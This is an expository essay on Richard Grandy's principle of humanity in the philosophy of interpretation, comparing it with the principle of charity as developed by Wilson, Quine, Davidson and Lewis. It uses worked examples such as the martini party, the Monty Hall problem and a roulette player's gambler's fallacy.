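# The principle of humanity: interpreting people by the errors we would expect of them

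## What problem do rules of interpretation solve?

The principle of humanity is a rule for working out what other people believe, want and mean. Someone who follows it attributes to a person the beliefs, desires and mistakes that we would expect of a human being in that person's situation. The philosopher Richard Grandy named the rule in 1973, as an alternative to an older one, the principle of charity, under which the interpreter makes people out to be right, or at least rational, as far as possible. (Ted Honderich's political principle of humanity and the principle of humanity in humanitarian law share only the name.)

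Interpretation here means assigning beliefs, desires and meanings to someone based on their behaviour, speech and circumstances. People do this all day, mostly without a rule they could state. We need a rule when the evidence alone doesn't settle what someone believes, wants or means.

### Belief, desire and meaning

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella from the stand on a dry morning and walks out. An onlooker will probably conclude that she expects rain and wants to stay dry. But she may expect sunshine and want shade, or think the umbrella belongs to a colleague and want to return it. Stranger combinations of belief and desire would also explain her action. She would do the same thing if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas draw rain down on whoever carries them.

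The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells a more everyday example of the pattern from Donald Davidson, one of the main philosophers of interpretation. A cook adds sage to a stew. The act is intentional if a desire to improve the taste and a belief that sage would do so together caused it. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

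Suppose the woman chooses by expected value. She takes the umbrella whenever *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability she gives to rain, *b* is the value she places on staying dry if it rains, and *c* is the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Let *c* be 2. If she thinks rain is only 5% likely but dreads getting wet (*b* = 100), *p* × *b* is 5. If she thinks rain is 90% likely but hardly minds getting wet (*b* = 3), it is 2.7. She takes the umbrella in both cases, so an onlooker can't tell from her choice which combination of belief and desire led to it. Watching her on other days would narrow the possibilities, but only if the onlooker assumes that her wants stay the same while her beliefs about the weather change, which is already an assumption about her mind.

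If the onlooker asks her and she says "It's going to rain," her answer settles the matter only if the onlooker knows what her words mean and takes her to be sincere. If the onlooker doesn't know what they mean, meaning becomes a third unknown. Davidson imagined a speaker who applies "blue" to emeralds and to other things that most people call green. Her interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that she means blue and falsely believes that emeralds are blue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which is right, and that the interpreter has to choose one scheme and keep to it.

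An interpreter cannot tell what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her sentences mean. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that a theory has to interpret a speaker's utterances and specify some of her beliefs at the same time, since the evidence cannot include detailed information about her beliefs and intentions.

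### Starting from nothing

In ordinary life the circle is hardly a problem, because we already share a language with our neighbours and know a great deal about them. To see what else interpretation depends on, philosophers imagine a case where we have neither the shared language nor the knowledge.

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a linguist translating a language wholly unknown to her without an interpreter, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. She tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker assents when another rabbit appears and dissents when an owl does. If the pattern holds, she has matched the two sentences in what Quine called stimulus meaning, roughly the sensory stimulations that would prompt assent or dissent.

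The match does not determine what "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" fits every yes and no equally well. Quine concluded that more evidence would not settle the question, because there is no further fact for the linguist to find.

Davidson adapted the scenario in 1973 and called it radical interpretation. His interpreter is allowed to know which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Those circumstances are ordinary objects and events, such as rain and rabbits, whereas Quine had used patterns of light on the eye. The interpreter seeks a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true. Davidson thought a translation manual was not enough for understanding because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, a manual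 might translate one language we do not understand into another.

A speaker called Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. The interpreter infers that "Es regnet" is true in Kurt's language if and only if it is raining. This inference goes from what Kurt *holds* true to what *is* true, which is safe only if Kurt is generally right about the weather, so the interpreter needs a rule to justify it.

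In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis argues that even complete physical evidence would not make such a rule unnecessary. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what sounds he absorbs and emits, what his particles are doing, and his whole physical history with the causal dependences within it. At the outset she knows nothing about what Karl believes, desires or means. To work that out from the physical facts, she needs principles that say how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what a person senses and to what a person does. Charity is the best known of these principles.

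### Charity, from a name to a whole mind

The name "principle of charity" comes from Neil L. Wilson, who in 1959 asked a much narrower question about how a proper name gets its reference. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. Nobody fits all five statements, but Julius Caesar fits four and Boudica's husband fits one. Wilson's principle is to pick the individual who makes the most statements true, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

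Wilson never argued directly for the rule. In *Knowledge and Content*, a study of how such principles developed, Siantonas (2023) argues on his behalf that if a word gets its meaning from its use, and no candidate fits that use perfectly, the natural choice is the one that fits best. This argument applies only if the interpreter already understands "conquered", "Gaul" and the rest of what Charles says.

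Quine had no such vocabulary to use, and he began with logic. If adding a particle to a short sentence regularly turns assent into dissent and vice versa, the linguist translates it as "not". If another particle joins two sentences into one that speakers accept exactly when they accept both parts, she translates it as "and". If she then reports that the tribe accepts statements of the form "*p* and not *p*", she has probably mistranslated a particle, by her own tests. Quine's general maxim was "One's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

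Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles, in which we weigh two improbable things and believe the less improbable one. On that reading, Quine's charity is only a check against gross error. The linguist may conclude that the tribe's cosmology is mistaken, but she should recheck any translation on which they believe that joyously dancing children are dead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Quine closer to Wilson, as someone who wants to make as many of the tribe's sentences true as possible. The maxim's wording favours Siantonas's reading, because it is about silliness, and many false beliefs are not silly.

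Davidson gives the rule a much larger role. The interpreter uses it to fix Kurt's beliefs provisionally so that she can work out what he means. She assumes that his simplest beliefs agree with her own, uses them to guess what his sentences mean, tests the guesses against what he says next, and then corrects the beliefs. She repeats this until the beliefs and meanings she assigns no longer need correcting. Davidson first described the aim as maximising agreement, which meant making Kurt right as often as possible in the interpreter's view. Later in the same 1973 paper, he wrote of optimising agreement instead, because some mistakes are likelier and easier to understand than others.

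Siantonas separates two reasons Davidson had for thinking that an interpreter needs charity. The first is that if we could not credit a creature with any tendency to be right, we would have no reason to treat it as believing or saying anything. The second concerns what a particular sentence is about: someone can be wrong about a thing only if he is right about a good deal of it. A man who says "There is milk in the fridge" may be mistaken, but unless he also believes that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold and that cold matters to milk, it becomes doubtful that he is talking about milk and a fridge.

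Davidson thought interpretation required finding so much truth in people's beliefs that he was willing to doubt that anyone had ever really believed the earth to be flat. A person so wrong, he argued, might not be thinking of the earth. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against named thinkers who held this view, and that it was not especially unreasonable until people had evidence against it, such as the different stars visible from distant places. The reply seems right, because the ancient belief is made intelligible by the evidence its holders had, which a count of their true beliefs leaves out.

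Lewis built the subject's evidence into the rule. He listed six constraints on interpreting Karl, several of them about language, and two carry most of the weight for beliefs and desires. Under his version of the Principle of Charity, the interpreter represents Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. A crude application would simply hand Karl our own opinions. But Karl has lived a different life, so Lewis proposed to hold constant something deeper: a method of getting from evidence to beliefs, and a system of basic values that yields desires once beliefs are in place. Writing *M* for the method and *V* for the values, the interpreter looks for a single *M* and a single *V* such that, approximately:

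- *M*(our evidence) = our beliefs, and *M*(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs
- *V*(our beliefs) = our desires, and *V*(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires

If Karl has only seen faulty maps, we should interpret him as having false beliefs about where the towns are. Lewis said we should ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training, which brings his principle of charity close to the rule Grandy had named a year earlier. The word "approximately" allows for the effects of upbringing on the method and the values themselves. For example, Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalisation, and may have learned to like raw eel.

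The companion constraint, the Rationalization Principle, ties attitudes to actions. Given the beliefs and desires the interpreter ascribes to Karl, the action he takes should have the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by how probable he thinks them) of all those open to him at that moment. An interpreter who used only this principle could conclude that the woman with the umbrella longs for a soaking and thinks umbrellas draw the rain. Charity rules that out, because nothing in an ordinary life would have given her reason to think so. But unless the interpreter also knows what forecast she has heard, Charity doesn't settle whether she dreads getting wet and thinks the risk is small, or hardly minds getting wet and thinks the risk is large.

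Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on what people say and too little on what else they do. He preferred to work out a person's attitudes from all of their behaviour, including speech, and only then to assign meanings to their words.

### True beliefs or reasonable ones

These versions of charity differ over what the interpreter should maximise. True beliefs are usually rational, but a belief can be one without being the other. Suppose a man standing well back from a window sees water running down the glass under a dark sky and says that it is raining, when the water is actually condensation. His belief is reasonable but false. Charles may present the opposite case. Siantonas points out that Wilson's description leaves open the possibility that Charles once memorised eight sentences about Caesar, half of them false, and has since forgotten most of the false ones. His remaining beliefs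 would then be mostly true, but by luck rather than good reasoning.

An interpreter who counts true beliefs will favour readings on which people resemble Charles, while one who looks for reasonable beliefs will readily accept the man at the window. Wilson plainly counted truths, and Lewis looked to what a person's evidence supports. Quine's talk of silliness and absurdity suggests a concern with reasonableness, although he put the point in terms of probability. Davidson is harder to place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has him aiming at intelligibility, which sometimes requires attributing a false belief. Siantonas thinks that he still relied mainly on truth, and the doubt about flat-earthers supports this.

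### A method or a definition

Charity might be advice for interpreters, or it might be part of an account of what it is to have beliefs. Sound advice can still sometimes mislead. The tribe might really be sillier than the linguist supposed, and then her charitable translation would be wrong. On the second view, the fact that an interpretation fits Karl best makes it true that he has the beliefs it attributes to him, rather than just being evidence that he has them.

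Quine's maxim is closer to advice. It gives the linguist a practical reason to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit-part", since conversation goes more smoothly that way, but it cannot make "rabbit" the one correct translation. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he said explicitly that he was not offering a method. He used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question. He held that our common-sense theory of persons partly defines belief, desire and meaning, so a person's system of beliefs and desires must more or less conform to the theory's principles to count as one. He left it to experience to confirm that nearly every human being has such a system.

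Davidson wrote at length about the evidence an interpreter could use, but he also held that charity is a condition of interpreting anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that an interpreter can withdraw any particular belief she has attributed, but not the principle of charity itself, because every interpretation presupposes it.

If interpreters may never give up a rule, no observation can count against it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a complaint of this kind about Lewis's two principles, arguing that on one reading, anything done by Karl, the person being interpreted, trivially confirms them. If charity is compulsory in this way, a psychologist who reports that people reason badly must have misinterpreted them, and no experiment could show that people are irrational.

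## What does the principle of humanity say, and how did Grandy argue for it?

Grandy put forward the principle of humanity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), which was meant to improve on the account of translation in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). As Siantonas reads him, Grandy wanted to know what makes one translation better than another in general, including translations between two speakers of the same language. He was less interested than Quine or Davidson in an interpreter who starts with no prior knowledge.

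According to Gibson's *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* (2010), Grandy took Quine to hold that a translator should make speakers agree with her on as many obvious truths as possible. (Gibson and Siantonas both doubt that Quine held this.) Grandy thought the rule was sound but too coarse, because obviousness comes in degrees and depends on what the speaker is attending to, what he expects, what instruments he has and what has happened to him before. Suppose a birdwatcher with binoculars sees at once that there is a heron on the far bank, while her companion, without binoculars, sees a grey post. If he says something that might mean "There's a heron" or "There's a post", the fact that the first translation would make him agree with her should count for very little.

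Grandy corrected the principle of charity so that agreement matters in proportion to how obvious the thing is to the speaker. He suspected that Quine had left out the speaker's situation because attention and expectation are hard to define in terms of behaviour. But the corrected rule is still a form of charity, and Grandy wanted to derive it from a more general principle.

### From translation to prediction

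Grandy started from the view that the main purpose of translation is to predict and explain what people do. Once we have translated what a person says, we can infer some of their beliefs and desires, and from those work out how they are likely to act.

The last step also requires an account of how beliefs and desires work together, because a list of them implies nothing by itself about what someone will do. If a woman expects rain and wants to stay dry, we can predict that she will take the umbrella only by assuming that she combines the belief with the desire. Grandy called this account a model of the agent.

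Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the option with the highest expected utility, is an obvious candidate. Grandy allowed that it might work if we knew all of a person's beliefs and desires, but objected that "this is not what we do in practice". Gibson notes that Grandy gave little argument for setting it aside, but the practical point seems fair. To calculate whether a guest will stay at a party, we would need to know how likely he thinks each outcome he cares about is and how much he values it, and nobody knows this even about a close friend.

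We use ourselves to predict what another person will do. We take the few of their beliefs and desires that seem relevant, suppose that we had them, and consider what we would do.

This works only if the other person's beliefs and desires are connected roughly as ours are. Siantonas gives the example of a bridegroom. Suppose we translate his words so that he wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy if he does. We can predict that he will dance, because we know that people's expectations at a wedding usually outweigh a fear of looking clumsy. Now suppose we translate his words so that he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve the number of shots that Leeds United, a football club, has on goal. We again have a belief and a desire, but we can't predict what he will do, because we don't know, for example, whether he wants Leeds to win or thinks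 fewer shots would mean more goals.

Grandy concluded that a translation is useless for our purposes if it connects a person's beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of". The principle of humanity, in its original form, therefore requires a translation to connect a person's beliefs and desires with each other and with the world in a pattern "as similar to our own as possible".

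The principle requires similarity in the pattern, so the beliefs themselves can be very different. A man might believe that a river spirit drowns anyone who crosses on a feast day, and so wait until the next morning to cross. His translator rejects this belief, but she can still see at once why he is waiting.

Grandy called the principle a "pragmatic constraint" on translation. Quine defended charity by appealing to probability, and Davidson by appealing to what it takes to have beliefs at all. Grandy argued instead that a translation that violates the principle is useless to the translator. His argument allows that a man might dance with an abacus because he thinks it affects Leeds United, but we couldn't use a translation that described him this way to predict what he will do next.

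This argument doesn't fully support the principle. It rules out translations we cannot follow, but under the principle we should choose the translation that makes the speaker as similar to us as possible. Suppose we can follow two translations equally well, but the first makes the speaker about as cautious as we are and the second makes the speaker rather more reckless. Grandy's argument gives us a reason to prefer the first only if it also makes better predictions, and similarity to us doesn't guarantee that.

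Grandy left partly open whether the most useful translation is also the correct one. Siantonas quotes him as writing that the answer depends on "one's view of the connection between evidence and truth". Gibson points out that valuing prediction doesn't require treating beliefs as convenient fictions, since a philosopher who thinks beliefs are real causes of behaviour will also expect true attributions of belief to predict well.

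### The man with a martini

Grandy tested the principle against truth-counting with a story about a party. Paul arrives and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who is drinking a martini but is not a philosopher. Another man, out of sight in the garden, is also drinking a martini and is a philosopher. Which man is Paul talking about?

An interpreter who maximises true beliefs should take Paul to mean the man in the garden, because that makes his sentence true. This holds even when she counts the rest of Paul's beliefs, since she can let him keep all his true beliefs about the man in front of him and add a true belief about the man in the garden instead of a false one. But Paul has never seen or heard of the man in the garden. Anyone at the party would think he was talking about the man in front of him and was wrong.

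The principle of humanity supports the ordinary verdict. In Paul's place, we would have no beliefs about a stranger in the garden, but we might easily form a false belief about someone in front of us, perhaps because he resembled a philosopher we knew. Grandy thought it better to attribute "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth". The choice of interpretation also affects what we expect Paul to do. If he wants to talk about Kant, he will walk up to the man in view, but an interpreter who took his belief to be about the man in the garden would expect him to go there.

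Gibson gives a variant that explains how the mistake arose. Paul hears someone call the man beside him Ron and describe him as a philatelist. He mishears both words and says, "John is a philosopher." By chance, there is a philosopher called John in the garden. The interpreter who counts truths now has more reason to think Paul means the man in the garden, since Paul has used that man's actual name. But two mishearings account for everything Paul said, and her reading doesn't explain how he came to know anything about John.

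These cases are a problem for an interpreter who judges an interpretation by how many true beliefs it attributes, but not for one who asks what Paul's evidence supports, as Lewis does, because Paul has no evidence about the man in the garden. Davidson had also allowed for intelligible mistakes by 1973.

### From belief to reference

According to Grandy, we would refuse to credit Paul with a belief about the philosopher in the garden because we hold a causal theory of belief. On this theory, people generally form beliefs about a physical object only if they have had some causal contact with it, however indirect. Grandy did not state the condition exactly. Gibson observes that it closely resembles one that Alvin Goldman placed on knowledge in 1967, extended to belief in general.

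Grandy then applied the condition to words. A translator who follows the principle of humanity will not attribute to Paul beliefs about things that have had no effect on him, so she will not take his words to refer to such things either. This led Grandy to a causal theory of reference. The causal connection can be indirect. If the host had told Paul on the telephone that a philosopher would be drinking a martini in the garden, a causal chain would run from the philosopher through the host's words to Paul. Paul might then be talking about the philosopher, even while looking at somebody else.

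Grandy's conclusion, that a word cannot refer to something that has never affected the speaker, is much stronger than the pragmatic complaint that a translation is no use to us. To get from the complaint to the conclusion, he needs the further premise that words refer to whatever the best translation assigns to them. Siantonas sees Grandy's willingness to draw the conclusion as a sign that he thought his account of translation had a great deal to do with what meaning is.

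It is also unclear whether the causal condition describes how people form beliefs or sets a standard for how they should. Gibson thinks it looks like a standard, and Grandy did give principles of epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justified belief) a large part in choosing between translations. But Grandy never said that all the relations in the pattern had to be good ones. Gibson therefore follows the philosopher Ed Stein, who reads humanity as allowing for reasoning that breaks the rules of logic or probability. If the pattern contained only good reasoning, an interpreter could use humanity to explain mistakes caused by bad evidence, such as Paul's mishearing, but not those caused by bad reasoning.

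### Projection in Quine and Dennett

The idea that we understand people by imagining ourselves in their place is older than Grandy's article. According to *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994), it came up in mid-century disputes over the methods of history and the social sciences, for example in R. G. Collingwood's work. It also appears in the book that Grandy was trying to improve on.

Quine was discussing indirect quotation, as in "He said that he was tired." When we quote someone directly, Quine thought, we report his utterance almost as we might report a bird call. When we quote him indirectly, we "project ourselves" into the state of mind we imagine he was in, and say in our own language what comes naturally to us in that state. Quine called this "an essentially dramatic act", and he thought reports of belief and desire worked the same way. We even do it with a mouse, putting into words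 a fear or a wish that the mouse could never express.

Grandy valued projection for the predictions it makes possible. Quine saw it as a reason to keep talk of beliefs and desires out of the strictest scientific language, though not out of daily life. He worried that projection has no firm standard of success, because when we imagine ourselves as someone else "we do not generally know how much reality to hold constant".

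He found the same difficulty in statements about what would happen if things were different, and adapted a pair of examples from Nelson Goodman. We might say that if Caesar were in charge of a modern war, he would drop the atom bomb, or that he would rely on catapults. Either can be right, depending on whether we imagine Caesar with our weapons or his own. The answer to "What would I believe in Paul's place?" also depends on what we imagine. An interpreter who knows every philosopher in town has to decide whether to imagine herself at the party with that knowledge. If she does, she won't make Paul's mistake in the imagined situation.

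In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett took up Quine's talk of drama and sorted rival approaches to interpretation into two kinds. Fodor and Lepore quote his definitions in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* Under a Normative Principle, we attribute to a creature the attitudes it "ought to have" in its circumstances. Under a Projective Principle, we attribute the attitudes we suppose we would have in those circumstances. Fodor and Lepore count principles of charity as Normative, and they object that projection makes what a person can believe depend on what her interpreter can say.

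People sometimes use Dennett's definition of the Projective Principle to define the principle of humanity, but it differs from what Grandy wrote. An interpreter who follows Dennett's principle begins by imagining herself in the other person's circumstances. Hans-Johann Glock, whose objection Gibson discusses, thinks this gets the order wrong. A person's position includes what he already believes and wants, so an interpreter can't put herself in it before she has interpreted him.

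Gibson replies that Grandy's condition does not require this. The interpreter can compare several interpretations, each assigning the speaker a set of beliefs and desires. She considers his surroundings and asks in which set the beliefs and desires relate to one another, and to those surroundings, most nearly as ours would. She needs to imagine herself in his place only afterwards, when she wants to predict what he will do.

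### Lewis's charity and Grandy's humanity

Lewis's principle of charity fits neither side of Dennett's division exactly. In his 1974 paper, Lewis requires that Karl believe what he ought to believe, which sounds Normative, but the method *M* that Karl shares with us is closer to Projective.

The two versions agree as long as our method is the one people ought to use. Suppose it has a flaw, so that people reliably draw the wrong conclusion from a certain kind of evidence, and Karl has evidence of that kind. Then *M*(Karl's evidence) includes the wrong conclusion. We should attribute the mistake to Karl if we go by the shared method, but not if we go by what he ought to believe. If we go by the shared method, Lewis's charity is much the same as Grandy's humanity, at least for the step from evidence to belief.

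Lewis and Grandy disagree more about how belief leads to action. Lewis also had the Rationalization Principle, under which Karl's actions should maximise his expected utility. Grandy had rejected decision theory as a model of the agent, so an interpreter who follows him can take Karl to make the same kinds of bad choices we do.

Lewis later moved towards interpreting Karl by what he ought to believe and want. In the 1994 version of his theory, as Siantonas presents it, Karl's beliefs come from a rational way of learning from experience, and Lewis no longer compares him with us. When Karl sees a rabbit, he gives up his assumption that there are no rabbits in the area rather than concluding that this one fell from a plane. His basic desires have to be reasonable too, so he may want a mug of coffee but not a mug of mud.

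### Two readings of "our own"

Grandy asked for a pattern "as similar to our own as possible", and "our own" could refer to the interpreter or to people in general. On the self-projection reading, an interpreter should attribute to a person the beliefs, desires and errors that the interpreter would have in that person's situation. On the empirical reading, the interpreter should attribute those that the evidence about human psychology leads us to expect of someone in that situation.

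An interpreter who thinks like most people will seldom notice the difference, but one who is immune to a common error will. The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, provides an example. A contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks the first door. The host knows where the car is and must always open a door that she has not picked and that hides a goat. He opens the third door and offers to let her switch to the second.

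Switching doors doubles her chance of winning. Her first choice had a one in three chance of being right, and that has not changed, because the host could have opened a door with a goat wherever the car was. The other two times in three, the car is behind the door he left closed. Most people new to the puzzle, however, think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car.

The contestant stays with her first door. Her interpreter is a statistician who saw the right answer immediately and has never been tempted by the wrong one. If he follows the self-projection reading, he will assume that she believes, as he would, that switching doubles her chance of winning the car. To explain why she stayed, he may then decide that she would rather have a goat, or that she suspects the host of breaking his rule and offering a switch only to people who have picked the car. If he follows the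 empirical reading, he will conclude that she wants the car, thinks the chances are even and sees no reason to switch.

These interpretations lead to different predictions. Suppose the host now offers her £50 to switch. If she thinks the chances are even, she should accept, since she expects to lose nothing by switching. If she wants a goat and understands the odds, switching would cut her chance of getting one from two in three to one in three, and £50 may not be enough to persuade her. If she suspects a trick, she will expect to lose the car by switching and will refuse.

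To save the self-projection reading, the statistician could try imagining himself as someone worse at probability, but he would have to know that most people get this puzzle wrong, and in which direction. He can't learn that from his own reactions. How he could learn it is a separate question. People who think we understand others by simulation (running our own reasoning on pretended inputs) disagree about it with those who think we rely on a theory of how minds work.

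Grandy's wording favours the self-projection reading. He proposed that we use ourselves as the model of the agent, and Siantonas sums up his rule as translating others so that they believe and desire as we do. But Grandy's argument counts against that reading. He wanted a model to predict people, and the statistician will predict the contestant better if he sets his own reaction aside and goes by how most people respond. If prediction is the aim, an interpreter's own mind is useful as a sample of how people think, and she should use a better sample whenever she has one.

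## Does it give different verdicts from charity?

A boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, uses this case to argue against Dennett's claim that when someone fails to act as a rational agent would, we first look for something the person may not have known or may have wanted, and only later question his rationality. If Dennett were right, we would first suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. Stich's own first thought is that the boy is not yet very good at doing sums in his head.

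Suppose the lemonade costs ten cents, the customer pays with a quarter and the boy hands back thirteen cents. He may be cheating, he may have slipped in his arithmetic, or he may think a quarter is worth 23 cents. An interpreter who counts true beliefs should conclude that he is cheating, because a cheat can know exactly what he owes. A slip would give him a false belief about the change, and a mistake about quarters would give him one about the coin as well. An interpreter who looks for sound reasoning should also reject the slip, since it is the only explanation on which the boy reasons badly. Some versions of charity, such as Lewis's later one, also require people to believe and want what they reasonably should. On those versions every explanation finds some fault with the boy, and the interpreter has to decide which fault is the smallest.

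An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity considers how common each explanation is among boys who sell lemonade. Children often get sums wrong. Few would cheat a neighbour for two cents, and hardly any who handle money are mistaken about what a quarter is worth. So she concludes that he got the sum wrong.

Her choice affects what she expects next. A boy who is bad at sums will sometimes give too much change, and will do worse when the sums are harder. A cheat will never deliberately give too much. A boy who thinks quarters are worth 23 cents will give too little change when customers pay in quarters, but too much when he gives quarters back. For example, if he owes someone 50 cents, he will hand over two quarters and four pennies.

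Stich thinks Dennett had a different sort of mistake in mind, one we can't imagine making ourselves. When someone seems to have made a mistake like that, we do look for strange beliefs or hidden motives. Stich contrasts two factory workers. Oscar, an engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have derived it at the time, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months later. Otto has memorised a plan that tells him to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. The light flashes and he does nothing. He says afterwards that he remembered the plan, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation.

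Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they already believed. If an interpreter counts every such failure as a departure from rationality, she finds the same kind of fault in both. But we accept Oscar's explanation and suspect that Otto is hiding something, because almost anybody would have seen what Otto missed, whereas nobody could have been expected to see what Oscar missed. The principle of humanity therefore explains when we should follow Dennett's advice and when we shouldn't.

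### Six reds in a row

The difference between the principles is easier to measure in a case with numbers. Suppose a roulette ball has landed on red six times running, and a player bets on black. A European wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black ones and a green zero, so if the wheel is fair, the chance of black is 18 in 37, or about 49%, whatever came before.

The player may have good reason to believe that this wheel favours black, perhaps from a long record of its results. (The six reds would not be the reason, since any bias they suggest is towards red.) Or she may believe that the wheel is fair and commit the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

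Grandy's wording gives no way to measure how similar to us a person is on a given interpretation. On the empirical reading of humanity, however, an interpreter can use probabilities. She needs to know how common each state of mind is among people in the player's position, and how likely someone in that state of mind is to make this bet. The figures here are invented for illustration.

| What the player believes | Share of players | Chance of betting on black | Product |
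|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel favours black (a rational belief) | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| The wheel is fair, but black is due (the gambler's fallacy) | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds between the two explanations as the ratio of the products. That ratio is 0.24 to 0.009, or about 27 to 1 in favour of the fallacy. The bet fits the rational belief slightly better, but this hardly matters because so few players hold that belief.

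These odds don't make the fallacy probable, because there are other explanations. Suppose the remaining 59% of players have no view about the next spin and bet on red or black at random. Their product is 0.59 × 0.5, or 0.295, and the probability of the fallacy is then only about 44%. To learn more, the interpreter could wait for a run of blacks. A player who thinks the wheel favours black should bet on black again, while one who commits the fallacy will tend to switch to red.

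An interpreter who follows charity counts an error against an explanation because it is an error, as well as because it is rare. We can represent this by dividing the product by some number *k* for each error the explanation attributes. If *k* is 1, she is following humanity, and an error counts against an explanation only to the extent that people seldom make it. If *k* is 10, she still prefers the fallacy to the rational belief, by about 2.7 to 1. If *k* is more than about 27, she prefers to attribute inside knowledge of the wheel to the player. Under strict charity, *k* has no upper limit, so she attributes the fallacy, however common, only when no error-free explanation is left. We follow much the same procedure if we question a person's rationality last, as Dennett says we do.

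Humanity does not always favour the explanation that attributes an error to the player. If the player belongs to a team that records thousands of spins to find faulty wheels, the interpreter might estimate that 30% of such people rationally believe the wheel is biased and 2% commit the fallacy. If the chances of betting on black under each explanation are the same as before, the odds are more than 20 to 1 in favour of the rational belief.

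### Did Davidson already allow for this?

Few philosophers have defended charity in so strict a form. In *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, Fitzgerald (2008) argues that Grandy's criticisms are sound against the principle Grandy attributed to Quine but do not apply to the one Davidson developed from it. Fitzgerald also thinks that humanity, when taken as an improvement on Davidson's principle, has its own problems.

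Much of what Davidson wrote supports this defence. He already allowed for "the relative likelihood of various kinds of mistake" in his 1973 paper, and Gibson collects several similar later remarks. Davidson thought an interpreter could tolerate disagreement about theoretical matters more easily than about what is evident, which is close to Grandy's point that agreement matters in proportion to how obvious the matter is. He let the interpreter take account of differences between individuals that might have caused an anomaly. He also came to agree with Lewis that the aim was to make a speaker as intelligible as possible, not to make her beliefs match the interpreter's.

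Davidson eventually divided charity into two principles. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought. According to a teaching page from Lander University, under the principle of correspondence she takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances. This second principle closely resembles the self-projection reading of humanity, at least for simple beliefs about one's surroundings.

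Davidson was not happy with the word "charity" either. In an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, he called it a misnomer because the principle is a condition of understanding people at all and has nothing to do with being kind to them. He said we have to see others as logical in the way we are, though only "up to a point". Elsewhere he called it the principle of rational accommodation, which removes the suggestion of kindness. His standard was still rationality, however, whereas Grandy's was likeness to us.

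Gibson argues for this reason that Davidson stopped short of the principle of humanity. Davidson's interpreter decides where to allow mistakes by relying on what we know about how evidence supports belief. Davidson described the method of interpretation as "nothing but epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning". Such an interpreter can readily accept a mistake that comes from poor evidence, such as Paul's mistake about the man with the martini. The roulette player's mistake is different, because she saw the same six spins as everyone else and drew a bad conclusion from them.

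A defender of Davidson could reply that even the gambler's fallacy makes some epistemological sense. If someone draws six red cards from a full pack without putting them back, 26 of the remaining 46 cards are black, so the chance of drawing a black card has risen from 50% to about 57%. The roulette player may be applying to the wheel a rule that works for cards. An interpreter can work out from the theory of evidence that this would be a mistake, but she needs psychology to know that people often make it.

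Taken literally, Davidson's 1973 remark about the likelihood of mistakes allows her to use psychology. His charity would then give the same verdict as humanity at the roulette table, and Fitzgerald's defence would succeed there. On Gibson's reading, the defence would fail. I cannot fully reconcile Davidson's statements.

Davidson had a reason to be cautious about psychology. His radical interpreter starts without knowing any of the speaker's beliefs, and Gibson points out that we can develop an empirical theory of human error only after attributing many beliefs to people. Using such a theory to explain how anyone attributes beliefs in the first place would therefore be circular. His interpreter could not consult her own reactions either, because she would need to know what she herself believes, and Davidson's account would have to explain that knowledge too. Gibson thinks Davidson could avoid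 the problem if the typical patterns of human thought, including some bad ones, were part of the concept of belief. Grandy did not face the problem because he was discussing translation and could assume that we know something about people's minds.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, defends charity in another way, by returning to Wilson's narrower question of what words refer to. On this account, charity and humanity need not compete. Suppose a hiker meets a bear. By imagining ourselves in his place, we can work out that he is probably frightened and wants to get away, but not what the word "bear" means in his language. Jackman uses charity only to settle the meaning. He thinks philosophers weakened charity into humanity unnecessarily, because they took charity to be a rule for attributing beliefs.

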